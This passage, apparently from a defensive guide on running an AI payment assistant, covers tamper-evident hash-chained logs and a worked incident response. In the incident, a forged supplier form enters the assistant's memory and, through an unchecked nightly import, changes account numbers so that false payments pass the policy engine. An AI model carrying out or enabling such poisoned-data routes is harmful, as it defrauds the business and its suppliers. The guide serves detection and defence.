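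| Memory | Each note the assistant saved or loaded, with its source | Where could the attack come back? |
| System activity | Programs started, files changed and connections attempted | Did anything happen outside the harness? |

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between information that influences an action and evidence that supports it. For example, a false note can cause an agent to make a payment, but it doesn't justify the payment. An investigator therefore needs both the text that was in the prompt and the independent record that the policy engine checked, and can't substitute the model's own explanation for either.

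Every tool call should include the task identifier, so that the company can match the harness's log with the payment server's and the bank's. Toyoda and colleagues treat certain kernel events that have no matching decision as findings to investigate, and the manufacturer could do the same. A connection to the bank without a matching decision may mean that something has bypassed the engine.

An intruder may try to alter the log. One defence is to give each entry *e*ᵢ a hash calculated from its own contents and the previous hash:

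*h*ᵢ = *H*(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

In a hash-chained log, changing an old entry changes every later hash. The company has to keep copies of recent hashes somewhere the assistant's machine can't write to, since an intruder could otherwise recalculate the whole chain. The method can't detect an entry that was false from the start. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on agent records and related foundations and found little reporting of logs that reveal tampering.

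Detailed logs also create a risk, because they would contain bank details and employees' correspondence. The Frontier Model Forum lists monitoring agents without compromising users' privacy as a problem that still needs research. Deleting the logs after a week would reduce the risk, but planted text can take much longer than that to have an effect.

### Responding to a false payment

Suppose the manufacturer later gives the assistant a tool that stores the details from suppliers' forms in a folder. Every night, a scheduled program copies them into the supplier database. This saves the purchasing staff some typing, but it also bypasses the phone call they make to confirm a new account number.

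On Monday, a criminal emails a forged form with a new account number for the steel supplier. The assistant saves the details, and the import program changes the database at 2 a.m. On Tuesday, a clerk asks the assistant to pay a genuine invoice for €4,000. The policy engine compares the payment's account number with the one in the database, finds that they match and allows the payment. On Friday, the supplier phones to ask where its money is. The payment passed every rule because the criminal's account number had reached the database through a scheduled job that the engine never checked.

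The head of IT stops the assistant before anyone knows how the attack worked. Background programs and scheduled jobs can keep running after the harness is closed, so she also disables the nightly import and cuts the machine's network connections. She doesn't wipe the machine. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recommends turning off automatic forwarding and making shared storage read-only at this stage, so a hidden instruction can't spread. Meanwhile, the finance director asks the bank to recall the €4,000. That request shouldn't wait for the investigation, because the criminal may move the money at any moment.

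Next, the company revokes the assistant's credentials. The token for Tuesday's payment has already expired, but the program that issues tokens has a long-lived login to the bank, and the import program has a database password. The company cancels both, along with the assistant's access to the mailbox. Staff do this from another machine, in case an intruder is watching the first one.

Before repairing anything, the investigators preserve the evidence by copying the logs, the import folder, the saved notes, the tool descriptions and the payment rules, and recording a hash of each copy. Replacing the model wouldn't end the incident, since the cause may lie in any of these. If a clerk deleted the suspicious email now, the investigators could lose evidence of how the incident began.

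They then trace the payment backwards. The bank's reference number leads to Tuesday's task, where the log shows a genuine invoice and a correct comparison with the database. The database history shows that the import program changed the account number on Tuesday morning. The import file leads to Monday's task, whose input contains the forged form. An investigator who stopped at Tuesday's task might conclude that the assistant had worked properly.

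To find other false changes made through the same weakness, the investigators also list every account number that the import program has changed and phone those suppliers. They find two more. The company has already sent €2,600 to one of the false account numbers, bringing the total to €6,600, and was due to pay the other on Monday. Without the database history, staff would have had to phone all 300 suppliers, which would have taken 50 hours at ten minutes a call.

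A person should lead this work, even if an AI agent helps to search the logs. *SecRespond* (2026) tested agents on investigating compromised computers. The agents could identify the problems that alerts had exposed, but they struggled to search the disk for others and to complete the repairs.

The company now restores the three account numbers, asks the bank to recall the second payment, and pays the two suppliers what it still owes them. If the recalls fail, it has lost €6,600.

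Software can automate part of such a response. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) presents a system that checks for harm after certain tool calls. If it finds any, it has the agent repair the damage, ends the task and writes a rule against similar actions. In tests on agents that wrote code, used a browser or acted in a simulated home, AIR detected harm, repaired it where repair was possible, and prevented a repeat, each more than 90% of the time. It raised no false alarms in 85 harmless tasks, but made them take at least 40% longer on average.

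However, Xiao and colleagues recorded no repair rate for 18 of the 25 categories of coding incident, including posting sensitive files online, because the harm couldn't be undone. AIR also relies on the agent's own reasoning, so text that has deceived the agent might deceive it again when it checks whether anything went wrong. In this case, an AIR check on Tuesday would have found a payment that matched the supplier's record. The manufacturer should assign repairs to staff and to software that doesn't read the suspicious material.

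Staff then clean the assistant's memory by deleting the details taken from the forged forms, along with any notes, summaries or search-index passages based on them. If they can't identify everything that came from the forms, they have to rebuild the memory and search index from a copy made before the first forgery arrived, then re-enter any genuine changes made since. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recommends keeping at least one backup offline or under separate administration, so that a compromised agent can't delete or corrupt it.

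Finally, the testers add the attack to their collection. The new test runs the nightly import and then a payment, because a test that ended with the assistant's reply on Monday would miss the attack. The testers also try the forged details in the other places where outsiders can write. The company blocks this route by preventing the import program from changing account numbers and requiring a record of a phone call before anyone else can change one.

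The assistant receives new credentials and returns to work in the same stages as a first launch. It prepares payments again only after it has passed the new tests, and sends them itself only after the investigators have accounted for every account number that the import program changed.
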